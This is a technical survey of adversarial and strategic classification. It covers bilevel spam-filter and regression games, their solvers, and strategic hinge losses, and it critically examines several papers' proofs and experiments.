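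For a single word, let β be the share of generated messages that don't contain it. The model draws a random number v between 0 and 1 for each message and includes the word if v is above β. This rule jumps from 0 to 1 at β, so Benfield and colleagues replace it with the smooth function

t(v, α, β) = (tanh(α(v − β)) + 1)/2,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and α sets its steepness. With α = 100 and β = 0.7, a draw of 0.75 gives 0.99995, which is nearly a whole word, and a draw of 0.71 gives 0.88.

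The random draws stay fixed during training, so the messages vary smoothly with α and β. For 1,000 words, the attacker chooses 2,000 numbers, together called θ, however many messages it generates. Since each word has its own draw, the model does not capture which words tend to occur together.

The learner minimizes F(w, θ), the loss on the original training data plus the loss on the generated messages. The attacker minimizes f(w, θ), the logistic loss on the generated messages with the labels reversed. A generated spam message with score s therefore adds log(1 + e⁻ˢ) to F and log(1 + eˢ) to f.

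This problem is hard because the attacker's cost isn't convex, as a case with one message and one word shows. Suppose the word has weight 10 and its draw is 0.5. If the attacker sets α = 100 and β = 0.6, the word is almost entirely absent, the score is about 0 and the attacker's cost is about 0.69. Setting α = −100 and β = 0.4 produces exactly the same message at the same cost. Halfway between these settings, at α = 0 and β = 0.5, the message contains half the word, its score is 5 and the attacker's cost is 5.01. A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

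### From two levels to a system of equations

For a convex problem, the KKT conditions identify the best replies. Without convexity, other replies can satisfy them too. Benfield and colleagues instead start from the attacker's lowest possible cost,

φ(w) = the minimum of f(w, θ) over all θ.

A reply is best exactly when f(w, θ) − φ(w) ≤ 0. Replacing the attacker's problem with this inequality is called the *value-function reformulation*. It is valid for any attacker's cost that has a minimum, but it introduces φ, which usually has no formula.

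Fortunately, φ drops out of the conditions for a solution. For a fixed w, the pessimistic learner looks for the θ that maximises F subject to the inequality. Attaching a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the inequality gives

F(w, θ) − λ(f(w, θ) − φ(w)).

Setting the derivative in θ to zero gives ∇θF − λ∇θf = 0. The learner's own condition is that the derivative in w is zero:

∇wF − λ(∇wf − ∇φ) = 0.

At a best reply, a small change in w changes the attacker's lowest cost only through the direct effect of w on f, so ∇φ equals ∇wf. The bracket is then zero, which leaves ∇wF = 0. Benfield and colleagues add the condition ∇θf = 0, which every best reply satisfies, and write λ as ζ² to keep it from being negative. The resulting system is

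∇wF = 0,

∇θF − ζ²∇θf = 0,

∇θf = 0.

With 1,000 words, it has 5,000 equations and only 3,001 unknowns, so an exact solution may not exist. The Levenberg–Marquardt method looks for the point where the equations come closest to holding. Write Φ for the list of left-hand sides and J for the matrix of their derivatives:

1. Solve (JᵀJ + ηI)d = −JᵀΦ for the step d, where I is the identity matrix.
2. Move along d, shortening the step if necessary, so that the sum of the squares of Φ falls.
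3. If progress over the last five steps has been slow, divide η by 10.
4. Repeat until the sum of squares is below 10⁻⁸, or stop after 1,000 steps.

A large η gives short, cautious steps. As η approaches zero, the method becomes the Gauss–Newton method, which is fast near a solution.

The matrix J contains second derivatives of both players' losses, so the standard hinge loss cannot be used. Benfield and colleagues use the logistic loss for both players, so their classifiers are robust forms of logistic regression, not SVMs.

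Solving the system doesn't guarantee a solution to the game. Once ∇θf = 0, the second equation reduces to ∇θF = 0, and ζ no longer matters. The equations then require only that both costs be flat, which can also happen at a poor reply. The theorem behind the system also requires that, near a solution, the attacker's cost rise at least in proportion to the distance from the nearest best reply. A smooth cost without constraints rises only with the square of that distance, so the condition can hold only where all nearby replies are equally good for the attacker.

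### Tests on email and product reviews

Benfield and colleagues tested the model on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, taken from the TREC spam-filtering competitions, and on about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of mobile phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items of each dataset, used the 1,000 most common words as features, and tested on the later items one year at a time. The attacker could generate only spam or fake reviews, in amounts from 5% to 25% of those in the training data.

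They measured performance with P4, which treats the two classes equally:

P4 = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)).

TP counts spam that the filter blocks, TN counts legitimate mail that it lets through, FP counts legitimate mail that it blocks, and FN counts spam that it misses. If 80% of the mail is spam, a filter that blocks everything has an F1 of 0.89 but a P4 of 0.

| Comparison | Email | Reviews |
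|---|---|---|
| With ordinary logistic regression, early years | No clear gain up to 2001, and generally worse | Worse or equal in 2004 and 2005 |
| With ordinary logistic regression, later years | Clearly better | Consistently better |
| With Brückner and Scheffer's model | Better in every year from 2003 for at least one amount of generated data | Worse for every amount in 2004–2006, at least equal for some amount from 2007, better for every amount in 2012–2014 |

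Setting the amount of generated data to 5% or 7.5% worked best. On the email data, 25% gave the worst results in every year except 2003. Benfield and colleagues conclude that too much generated data gives the attacker unrealistic influence over training.

Several of these comparisons count a year as a success if any of the seven amounts did well. A provider has to choose one amount before the future mail arrives, so it can't expect to do as well as the best of the seven.

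The email results also reveal less about spam senders than the yearly test sets suggest. According to Cormack's *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview*, the organisers collected extra spam in May 2006 and altered its headers to match the dates of older legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) reports that they added about 22,000 of the 24,912 spam messages in the English collection this way. The 2007 competition's mail covers only about three months, so the earlier years must come from the 2006 collection. Most of the spam in those years was therefore the same age, and changes in senders' tactics can't explain much of the difference between one year and the next. The reviews are better evidence, although the performance of ordinary logistic regression declined less on them, which may mean that fake reviewers adapted less.

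The results were also very sensitive to the starting value of β. Benfield and colleagues got the most consistent results by starting with word frequencies from a random sample of real messages, but the results still varied from sample to sample. This is likely because they start with α = 1000, which makes the curve t extremely steep near β and almost flat elsewhere. At a draw 0.02 away from β, the slope is only about 10⁻¹⁴. For most words in most messages, the slope therefore gives the solver almost no information about how to change β, and the generated messages may stay close to where they started.

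### Does pessimism make a difference?

Benfield and colleagues argue that their model is more realistic because it allows several best replies and assumes that the attacker picks the most harmful one. They prove in their first proposition that such ties exist, using pairs of settings like (100, 0.6) and (−100, 0.4) above. But the two settings in each pair generate identical data, so the learner's loss is the same for both. Optimistic and pessimistic learners would therefore train the same classifier, and the example gives no reason to prefer pessimism.

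Ties make no difference in the experiments either. The attacker there generates only spam (or only fake reviews) and wants every score to be as low as possible. The ideal message contains every word with a negative weight and no word with a positive weight. Since tanh never reaches −1 or 1, the attacker can get arbitrarily close to this message but can't generate it exactly, so it has no best reply unless all the weights are zero. All nearly best replies have scores close to the minimum, so they give the learner nearly the same loss.

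This ideal attacker is as unrestricted as the free-range attacker at full strength, which made a robust SVM give every example the same label. Here the original training data limit the damage, which may be why small amounts of generated data worked best. The gains over Brückner and Scheffer's model must come from something other than pessimism, such as keeping the original word features or adding new spam to the training data.

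Pessimism matters only if the attacker is indifferent between replies that give the learner different losses. This can happen with the reversed hinge loss, max(0, 1 + s), when there is no transformation cost, because a sender then has zero loss at any score of −1 or below. The learner's hinge loss on spam is 2 at a score of −1 and 5 at a score of −4, so an optimistic learner would prepare for the first and a pessimistic learner for the second. Benfield and colleagues' solver can't handle the reversed hinge loss because of its corner. Brückner's trigonometric loss would work, since it is smooth enough for the solver and also flat beyond its bend.

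There is some direct evidence for pessimism. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, report that a pessimistic model did better than an optimistic one at classifying spam across different email collections. Their algorithm also avoids second derivatives. It keeps two copies of the attacker's reply, y and z, and works with

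F(w, y) − ρ′(f(w, y) − f(w, z)),

plus small terms that make the problem smooth. The copy z moves to lower the attacker's cost. The copy y moves to raise the learner's cost, with a penalty ρ′ if it costs the attacker more than z does. Each round takes one small step for y and z and then one for w, and the penalty grows over time, so that y approaches the most harmful of the attacker's best replies.

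On an artificial problem with 100 variables per player, where ties between the follower's best replies affect the leader, the algorithm's error in the leader's choice was about 10⁻¹⁰, compared with about 0.1 for two earlier gradient methods. But the convergence proof assumes that the attacker's cost is convex in the attacker's reply and that the learner's cost is concave in that reply. The logistic and hinge losses are convex in the score, so a learner's cost made up of either alone doesn't meet this condition.

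### Limiting how far the data can move

The attacker in the 2024 model can generate nonsense if nonsense evades the filter. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues therefore give the attacker m real messages to alter and require each one to stay similar to its original. They represent messages with BERT, a language model that turns text into a vector, and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

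In their example, a spam message warns that the reader's account "has been compromised". Rewording this to say that the account is in danger gets the message past a simple classifier. The reworded message has a similarity of 0.992 to the original, and the attacker's cost is 0.869. A string of random letters has a cost of only 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would prefer it. However, its similarity is 0.735, so a minimum similarity δ of 0.9 would rule it out.

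Over 100 random starting points, the restricted model gave much more consistent results than the 2024 model, but only slightly better scores. It was more consistent partly because it stays close to ordinary logistic regression. At the settings used for the comparison, m = 2 and δ = 0.999, its P4 typically differed from ordinary logistic regression's by only about 0.014.

The 2025 paper also proves that ties exist between messages that really are different. The attacker removes one feature and changes another to compensate, which leaves the score the same. The learner's loss depends only on the score, so this tie is harmless too. Every tie between best replies is harmless in this model. The similarity limit applies to each message separately, so every best reply must give each spam message its lowest permitted score, which results in the same loss for the learner.

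*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) extends the approach to predicting numbers. For example, a homeowner might misreport the distance to the nearest station to get a higher valuation. The learner minimises the squared error (w·x − y)², where y is the true value, and the attacker minimises (w·x − z)², where z is the prediction the attacker wants.

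The tests used 4,898 wines with quality ratings and 414 houses with sale prices, with 80% of each dataset for training. Simulated attacks targeted 10% of the test examples, aiming for values two standard deviations above the true ones. On both datasets, the error was lowest with δ = 0.95 and was below that of ordinary linear regression. The best results came from assuming that the attacker controlled one training example for wine and two for houses, although 13 to 23 worked about as well for houses. With larger numbers, the error settled at roughly the level of ordinary regression. The simulated attackers responded to one fixed set of initial weights rather than to each trained model, so the tests don't measure how well the robust model withstands an attacker who knows it.

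The paper also uses the size of the attacker's changes to judge which features are vulnerable. In the wine data, residual sugar changed most and chlorides changed little, so the paper treats chlorides as easy to exploit. But a feature may also change little because its weight is small and the attacker has little reason to alter it.

A more serious problem is that cosine similarity ignores vector length. If the model predicts 0.5 and the attacker wants 0.7, multiplying every feature by 1.4 gives 0.7 and keeps the similarity at 1. The attacker can therefore reach any positive target, whatever δ is, as long as the original prediction is positive. The learner's loss on that example is (z − y)² for all weights that make the original prediction positive, so the learner can't reduce it by anticipating the attack. Among models with positive predictions for the attacker's original examples, the exact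 solution of the game is ordinary regression on the data that the attacker doesn't control. The improvements in the tests must therefore come from the solver's approximate solutions rather than from solving the game as stated. Limiting how far the data can move, instead of the angle, would prevent this.

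## Squared loss, for which the game can be solved exactly

Bishop, Gerding and Tran-Thanh (2020), in *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data*, had already studied a regression game that penalises the attacker for the squared distance that the data move. As before, both players have squared loss and the attacker has a target for each prediction. The game's best solution can be found efficiently, even though the problem isn't convex and bi-level problems are hard in general.

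### From hinge loss to squared loss

When labels are +1 and −1, the squared loss (score − y)² equals (1 − y·score)². This is the square of the hinge loss, without the cut-off at zero. Putting it into the soft-margin problem gives the least-squares SVM:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (C/2) Σᵢ eᵢ² over w, b and e

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 1 − eᵢ for every i.

The constraints are now equations instead of inequalities, so training only requires solving a system of linear equations. But the change also removes two useful properties of the SVM.

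First, the solution is no longer sparse. Setting the derivative with respect to eᵢ to zero gives αᵢ = Ceᵢ, so an example has zero weight only if its score is exactly 1 on the correct side. Nearly every training example becomes a support vector, and moving almost any of them changes the classifier a little.

Squared loss also penalizes examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. A spam message with a score of 3 has a squared loss of 4, the same as a spam message with a score of −1 that the filter lets through. Their hinge losses are 0 and 2. A few very obvious spam messages can therefore pull the boundary away from where it would best separate the difficult cases.

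Bishop and colleagues' game is simpler still, because the learner has no constant b and no penalty on ‖w‖. In their main example, an insurer predicts medical costs, and customers misreport their details to get a lower quote. The insurer trains its model on a small sample it has paid to verify, and customers then respond to the finished model. The learner must know the target zᵢ for every training example. A spam filter could set zᵢ = −1 for all mail, since every sender wants a low score.

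### The attacker's best reply

Given w, the attacker chooses a new version x̂ of each example x to

minimise (w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖².

The constant γ plays the part that ρ played in the prediction game. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x̂ = x + ((z − w·x̂)/γ) w,

so the example again moves along w. Write s for the original score w·x and ŝ for the new score w·x̂. Multiplying both sides by w gives ŝ = s + α(z − ŝ), where α = ‖w‖²/γ, and therefore

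ŝ = (s + αz)/(1 + α).

The new score is a weighted average of the original score and the attacker's target. For example, if the original score is 1, the target is −1 and α is 1, the new score is 0, halfway to the target. Larger weights increase α, which brings the new score closer to the target. The size of each move has a formula here, whereas in the logistic game it had to be computed numerically.

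The formula can also move a message in a direction no real sender would choose. If α = 1, a spam message with a score of −3 and a target of −1 moves up to −2, which makes it look more like spam.

With X for the matrix whose rows are the training examples, and y and z for the lists of labels and targets, the learner's problem is

minimise ‖(Xw + αz)/(1 + α) − y‖² over w, with α = ‖w‖²/γ.

Suppose the only training example has x = 1, y = 1 and z = −1, and γ = 1. Ordinary least squares picks w = 1, which fits the label perfectly, but the attacker then lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the loss is 1. A learner who expects the attack maximises the score after it, (w − w²)/(1 + w²), which gives w ≈ 0.41. The attack then lowers the score from 0.41 to 0.21, and the loss is 0.63.

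### From semidefinite programs to a sphere

Bishop and colleagues solve this problem by bisection. They guess the lowest possible loss, test whether any w can do better, and halve the range of possible values after each test. Every test is a semidefinite program, a convex problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. In *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that bisection needed about 30 of these programs for each problem they tried, and showed that the problem can be solved with only one.

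To see why, multiply the learner's loss by (1 + α)² and call the result f(w, α), which is quadratic. The lowest loss is the largest number μ for which

f(w, α) − μ(1 + α)² ≥ 0 whenever ‖w‖²/γ = α.

A result called the S-lemma removes the condition on α. The statement holds exactly when some number λ makes

f(w, α) − μ(1 + α)² + λ(‖w‖²/γ − α) ≥ 0

for *all* w and α. A quadratic function is never negative exactly when its matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the whole game becomes a single semidefinite program with two unknowns, μ and λ. The matrix has n + 2 rows for n features, however, which makes the program slow to solve when n is large.

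Wang, Chen and colleagues then change coordinates so that almost all the off-diagonal entries of the matrix become zero. The condition on the matrix splits into small separate constraints, roughly one per feature, and the problem becomes a second-order cone program like the one for the Euclidean robust SVM. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds, the single semidefinite program took 178 and the cone program took 0.37. They describe the cone program as over 20,000 times faster than bisection, but the ratio falls to about 9,700 when the 0.41 seconds spent changing coordinates are included.

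That change of coordinates requires a full set of eigenvectors, which takes time roughly proportional to n³, even if most of the data are zeros. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, avoid it with a different change of variables:

w̃ = 2w / (√γ(1 + α)) and α̃ = (α − 1)/(α + 1).

Since ‖w‖² = γα,

‖w̃‖² + α̃² = (4α + (α − 1)²)/(α + 1)² = 1,

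so each choice of w corresponds to a point on a sphere of radius 1. The prediction after the attack becomes

z/2 + (α̃/2)z + (√γ/2)Xw̃,

which has no fraction and is linear in the new unknowns. The learner now has an ordinary least-squares problem, except that the solution must lie on the sphere. Zero weights correspond to the point with α̃ = −1. No finite w corresponds to the opposite point, α̃ = 1, which the learner approaches as the weights grow without limit and every prediction approaches the attacker's target. Once the best point on the sphere is known, w = √γ·w̃/(1 − α̃) recovers the weights.

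Wang, Huang and colleagues solve the sphere problem with a Krylov method, which searches a small set of directions built by repeatedly multiplying by the data matrix. These multiplications can skip zeros in the data. The time to come within ε of the lowest loss is roughly proportional to N/√ε, where N is the number of non-zero entries.

Solving the game exactly also improved predictions. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested their exact methods on data about 1,599 red wines whose producers wanted higher quality ratings. The methods had a lower average error than both ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on ‖w‖²) and Brückner and Scheffer's local method. Bishop and colleagues report that their method halved the error in some tests. In these tests, though, the learner knew the simulated attackers' targets. The tests also involved predicting numbers, so they don't show how well a spam filter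 trained this way would classify mail.

### One stored factorisation

In April 2026, Wei and colleagues proposed another way to solve the sphere problem, using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). Write r for the list of unknowns (w̃, α̃). Apart from a constant, the learner's loss is r·Hr + 2g·r, where the matrix H and the vector g depend only on the data and γ. The method keeps two copies of the unknowns, r and s. Only s has to lie on the sphere, and a third vector v records how far the copies have disagreed so far. For a chosen constant η > 0, each round has three steps:

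1. Solve (H + ηI)r = −g + η(s + v) for r.
2. Set s = (r − v)/‖r − v‖, which is the point on the sphere nearest to r − v.
3. Add s − r to v.

The first step takes the most computation, but its matrix never changes, so Wei and colleagues factorise it once, into a triangular matrix and its transpose, and store the result. Each later round only has to solve two triangular systems. For a matrix with no zeros and 30,000 features, the factorisation takes about 9 trillion operations and each later round takes on the order of a billion. If most of the data are zeros, the factors can be mostly zeros too, which makes both the factorisation and the later rounds much faster. On the wine data, with η between 2.5 and 25, the loss came close to its lowest value within 20 rounds.

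The table gives Wei and colleagues' times in seconds for artificial data with 30,000 features. The "Krylov" column is for the solver that performed best in the 2022 tests.

| Examples | Non-zero entries | Cone program | Krylov | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.01% | 342 | 1.347 | 0.684 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 433 | 1.694 | 2.006 |
| 90,000 | 0.01% | 490 | 2.779 | 8.972 |
| 15,000 | 1% | 516 | 6.479 | 62.835 |

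ADMM was about twice as fast as the Krylov solver when there were half as many examples as features. It was slower with equal numbers, and more than three times slower with three times as many examples as features. ADMM also needs extremely sparse data to be faster. A density of 0.01% means that an example has about three non-zero features out of 30,000. An email with 300 different words from a 30,000-word dictionary has a density of 1%, and at that density the Krylov solver was almost ten times faster.

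Even the advantage in the first row is doubtful. Wang, Huang and colleagues timed the same Krylov solver on artificial data of the same size and density, and it took 0.037 seconds, not the 1.347 that Wei and colleagues report. Their computer was older, and the cone program took 991 seconds on it instead of 342. It is hard to see why a newer computer would speed up one method and slow the other by a factor of 36, and Wei and colleagues don't discuss the difference. If the earlier time is right, the Krylov solver is faster in this case too.

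### Is the solution really the best one?

A point on the sphere that satisfies the first-order (KKT) conditions is not always globally optimal, although Wei and colleagues claim that it is. Suppose we want the point on a sphere of radius 1 that is nearest to a point c at distance 2 from its centre. The line through c and the centre meets the sphere at two points, and both satisfy the first-order conditions, but one is the nearest point to c, at distance 1, and the other is the farthest, at distance 3.

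For the learner's problem, the first-order conditions are

(H + λI)r = −g and ‖r‖ = 1

for some number λ. The missing condition, which Wang, Huang and colleagues state, is that H + λI must have no negative eigenvalues. With this condition, r must be optimal, because for any other point r′ on the sphere

loss(r′) − loss(r) = (r′ − r)·(H + λI)(r′ − r),

and the right-hand side can't be negative. In the example with c, H is the identity matrix. H + λI is then 2I at the nearest point, which passes the test, and −2I at the farthest point, which fails.

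A solver that keeps lowering the loss is unlikely to end at a maximum, but the game can have a local minimum that isn't the best solution. This happens, for example, with γ = 1 and two training examples that have a single feature. The first has x = 1, a label of 0.1 and a target of 0, and the second has x = 0, a label of 1 and a target of 2. After the attack, the predictions are w/(1 + w²) and 2w²/(1 + w²). At w = 1 the learner's loss is 0.16, which is the lowest possible. At w = −1 the loss is 0.36, and small changes to w in either direction increase it. The smallest eigenvalue of H + λI is 0.05 at w = 1 and −0.05 at w = −1, so only w = 1 passes the test. ADMM settles at w = −1 if it starts nearby with v = 0 and η = 2.5.

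The same example contradicts a step in Wei and colleagues' proof, where they argue that the problem with two copies of the unknowns has the same optimal value as its dual. This dual has the same value for the surface of the sphere as for the solid ball inside it. Here the ball contains a point with zero loss, so the dual's value is 0, while the lowest loss on the surface is 0.16.

The claim is nearly right when there are more features than examples. H then has at least two zero eigenvalues, so the missing condition becomes λ ≥ 0. If λ is negative, some small move along the sphere lowers the loss, so every local minimum is global. ADMM could still stop at a maximum or a saddle point, but a slight disturbance would tend to move it away.

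In practice, ADMM's loss differed from that of the exact cone program by at most 0.0081% on data about wines, house prices and insurance costs, and by at most about 0.00001% on dense artificial data. The wine and insurance data have far more examples than features, so false minima were possible there, but ADMM evidently didn't stop at one. To be certain that a solution isn't a false minimum, a learner can calculate λ = −r·(Hr + g) after the run and check that λ plus the smallest eigenvalue of H isn't negative.

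## People who want a favourable decision

The insurance customers in the regression game wanted a lower quote, so even a small change in the prediction mattered to them. But a loan applicant is either approved or rejected, and gains nothing from exceeding the threshold by a wide margin. *Strategic classification* studies people who know the classifier and change their features, at some cost, to get the decision they want. In *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification* (2024), Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues credit Moritz Hardt and colleagues with introducing the problem in 2016 as a Stackelberg game.

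Here y = +1 stands for an applicant who deserves approval, for instance because they will repay the loan. The classifier approves anyone who scores zero or more, so every applicant wants a high score, whereas the spam senders wanted a low one.

Applicants want approval, whether or not it is the right decision, and have no wish to harm the learner. A worst-case attacker, by contrast, gains whenever the classifier is wrong. If a loan applicant who would repay falls just below the approval threshold and changes a few features to reach it, the change corrects the learner's mistake.

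### Who moves, and how far

Suppose approval is worth +1 to the applicant and refusal −1. An applicant with features x picks new features x′ to

maximise sign(w·x′ + b) − cost(x, x′).

Turning a refusal into an approval gains 2, so it is worth doing only if it costs no more than 2. If the cost equals the distance moved, the cheapest way to get approved is to go straight to the boundary and stop there. An applicant therefore moves only if

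−2‖w‖ ≤ w·x + b < 0,

and ends with a score of exactly zero. Everyone else stays put, because they either have approval already or are too far away.

The applicants' response is discontinuous, unlike the smooth response in the prediction game. If ‖w‖ = 1, an applicant with a score of −1.99 moves to the boundary, while one with a score of −2.01 doesn't move at all. But the response depends only on where the boundary is, so rescaling the scores without changing any decision doesn't affect what applicants do, though it does affect the linear attacker.

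### Why the ordinary hinge loss misleads training

*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) shows why the obvious training method, applying the hinge loss where each applicant would move, works badly. Everyone who moves ends with a score of zero and a hinge loss of 1, whether they started 0.1 or 1.9 from the boundary and whether or not they deserve approval. Small changes to the classifier leave the losses at 1, so these losses give training no slope to follow. The loss also jumps at the edge of the band. With ‖w‖ = 1, a deserving applicant's loss is 1 if they start at a score of −1.99 and 3.01 if they start at −2.01.

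The margin also stops being useful. As soon as one person moves, the nearest example lies on the boundary and the margin is zero. This is true of every boundary that separates the moved data and lets somebody move, so the SVM can't use the margin to choose between them.

Levanon and Rosenfeld instead measure from where people start. An applicant ends up with approval exactly when w·x + b + 2‖w‖ is at least zero, so this sum can replace the score in the hinge loss. The result is the *strategic hinge loss*,

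max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2‖w‖)).

The *strategic margin* is the smallest value of yᵢ((w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖ + 2) over the training examples. This expression gives the distance from each person's original position to a boundary 2 units further down.

With ‖w‖ = 1, an undeserving applicant with a score of −1.5 now has a loss of 1.5, and one with a score of −2.5 has a loss of 0.5. The loss reaches zero at −3, where the applicant is one unit too far away to reach a favourable decision. The formula doesn't contain the applicant's response, so a gradient method can minimise it without recalculating which applicants move.

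In Levanon and Rosenfeld's tests on artificial data, both losses came close to the best possible accuracy on easy problems, but the strategic hinge needed fewer training examples. On a harder problem, with the two classes closer together, training on the moved points never reached the best accuracy. It also did badly on its own training data, so overfitting wasn't the cause.

### When the result is an ordinary SVM

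If everyone wants approval and faces the same cost, and b is free, the learner doesn't need the new loss. Adjusting the constant offsets the shift, as in the spam game where all mail shifted equally. Substituting b′ = b + 2‖w‖ turns the strategic hinge loss into the ordinary one, so the learner can train an ordinary SVM on the original data and subtract 2‖w‖ from its constant. For example, if the ordinary SVM has ‖w‖ = 0.5 and b = 1, the strategic one has the same w and b = 0.

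A similar result holds for the plain count of errors. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) proves that the shifted classifier makes the same decisions after people move as the original classifier made before they moved. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) also obtains the best linear classifier by such a shift.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that their result doesn't justify training with an ordinary hinge loss and then shifting, which they say is why the strategic hinge loss is needed. But when b is free and unpenalised, training with the strategic hinge loss gives the same classifier as training with the ordinary one and then shifting, so if one is poor the other is too. The equivalence also matters for Levanon and Rosenfeld's tests, which use the accuracy of an ordinary SVM on people who don't move as an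 upper limit for the applicant problem. The shifted SVM reaches exactly that accuracy on people who do move.

This still holds if we measure cost differently, for example because some features are harder to change than others. The most an applicant can add to the score is then u‖w‖∗, where u is the length of the longest move worth making and ‖·‖∗ is the dual of the norm that measures cost. That amount is the same for every applicant, so adjusting b can offset it.

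### When the boundary changes direction

Levanon and Rosenfeld's general model gives each person a desired decision z, which is +1 or −1. The loss becomes

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b + 2z‖w‖)).

Setting z = 1 for everyone gives the applicants. Setting z = −y gives people who always want the wrong decision, and the formula is then the robust hinge loss for a Euclidean attacker with ε = 2. Setting z = y gives people who want the correct decision. On separable data, none of these three settings changes the direction of the widest-margin boundary, because everyone in a class wants the same decision and so moves in the same direction.

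The direction can change when people in the same class want different things. Suppose a school assigns pupils to an advanced course using a test result and a measure of enthusiasm. Pupils who belong in the course have a test result of 3, and the others have −3. Half of each group have an enthusiasm of 4 and want to get in, while the other half have −4 and want to stay out.

If nobody moves, the best boundary uses only the test result and has a margin of 3. Once pupils respond, the same boundary has a strategic margin of 1, because half of each group pushes towards the wrong side. Turning the boundary by 30 degrees, so that w is proportional to (0.87, −0.5), raises the strategic margin to 2.6. The negative weight on enthusiasm cancels the push that the school expects from keen and reluctant pupils.

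The direction can also change if people in the same class have different costs, since some then move further than others. A learner who can't adjust b freely may have to change w as well.

Levanon and Rosenfeld are especially interested in people who want correct decisions, such as users of a recommendation service. These users are wrong about their own case with some probability ε, so a share ε of those close enough to change their result end up with the wrong one. If 40% of users are close enough and ε is 10%, they add 4 percentage points to the error rate. The learner benefits from letting users respond if this figure, plus the errors on users too far away to change their result, is below the best error rate possible when nobody responds.

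They tested this idea on ratings of 300 coats by 290 shoppers. They simulated the shoppers' responses by having each one change their profile so that the system's predictions better matched ratings they had already given. With 24 such ratings per shopper, the strategic hinge improved accuracy by up to 6.4% over the ordinary hinge. With 12, it achieved most of that gain.

### When the learner doesn't know the costs

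The shifted SVM relies on the learner knowing that people can move a distance of exactly 2. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld study a learner who must guess this in one attempt. They prove that for any two different weightings of the features in the cost, there is a population on which a classifier that is perfect under one does badly under the other. In their construction, the deserving and undeserving applicants lie on two parallel planes so close together that even a slightly wrong shift puts both groups on the same side of the decision boundary.

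Misjudging how far people can move can also raise the error rate on less contrived data. Suppose there are two equally common groups of applicants, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and their centres are 4 apart. With the right threshold, the error rate is 2.3%. By Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's formula, it rises to 8% if the learner's estimate of how far people can move is off by 1, and to 25% if it is off by 2.

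The error is the same whether the learner overestimates or underestimates how far people can move, so overestimating to be cautious doesn't help. It sets the bar too high, and some deserving applicants can't move far enough to reach it.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore choose a set of plausible costs and minimise the strategic hinge loss under the worst of them. Each cost affects the loss only through k = u‖w‖∗, the most that people can add to their scores. Their algorithm finds the worst k by sorting the training examples and checking every point where the slope of the loss changes. But the average loss is convex in k, so it must be highest at one end of the range, where the cost of moving is either the lowest or the highest plausible. The algorithm could therefore check only the two ends.

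The learner must then minimise this worst-case loss over w and b. The loss isn't convex, because a larger ‖w‖∗ lowers the loss on deserving applicants. With one known cost, replacing b with b′ removes the problem, but a range of costs has no single shift to absorb. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld add the penalty λk, where λ is at least the share of deserving applicants. For one such applicant with score s, adding k to the loss gives

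max(0, 1 − s − k) + k = max(k, 1 − s),

which is convex in w and b. The learner can then alternate between finding the worst cost and taking a small step down the slope of the loss.

Uncertainty about costs can also change the angle of the decision boundary. If the cost of changing one feature is very uncertain, putting weight on that feature widens the range of possible shifts, so the learner has a reason to rely on it less. The work is entirely theoretical, and its guarantee doesn't apply if the true cost is outside the chosen set.

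### Curved boundaries

When the boundary is straight, everyone who moves goes in the same direction, but when it is curved, people move in different directions and the shape of the boundary changes. Suppose the classifier approves everyone inside a circle of radius r. People can move up to 2 to get inside, so in effect it approves everyone who started inside a circle of radius r + 2.

No classifier can therefore approve a group of deserving people who fit inside a circle of radius less than 2 and refuse everyone around them. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld (2025) prove several such limits in *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers*. If α is the distance people can move, the effective boundary can't bend around the approved side more sharply than a circle of radius α. Gaussian-kernel classifiers and neural networks can normally approximate any boundary, but they lose that ability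 when people can move.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld show this with applicants placed on a line, where every deserving applicant has an undeserving one just to the left and another just to the right. A flexible classifier gets everybody right if the applicants stay still, but once they can move, it can do no better than refusing everyone. The results on randomly generated data were less extreme. The best possible accuracy fell as the classes became more mixed, but curved boundaries could still do much better than straight ones.

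Training on such boundaries is hard because the applicant's best move usually has no formula. Geary, Gao and Gouk proposed a way to approximate it in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (June 2026). An older method replaces the yes-or-no decision with the score h and lets each person maximise h(z) − cost(x, z), where z is the new position. With a linear classifier and a squared cost, this moves everyone by the same amount along w, like the linear attacker in the prediction game, so some people overshoot the boundary and others stop short of it.

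Geary and colleagues instead look for the cheapest move that gets approval:

minimise cost(x, z) over z

subject to h(z) ≥ γ and cost(x, z) < 2,

where γ is a small positive number. They attach a multiplier to each constraint, then lower the resulting Lagrangian in z while raising it in the multipliers. If the final z breaks either constraint, the person stays at x. The search may miss a worthwhile move, but it never reports one that a rational applicant would reject. For ordinary neural networks it found more people who could game the classifier than the older method did on eight of nine datasets. Among bank customers, for example, it found 12.8% instead of 0.4%.

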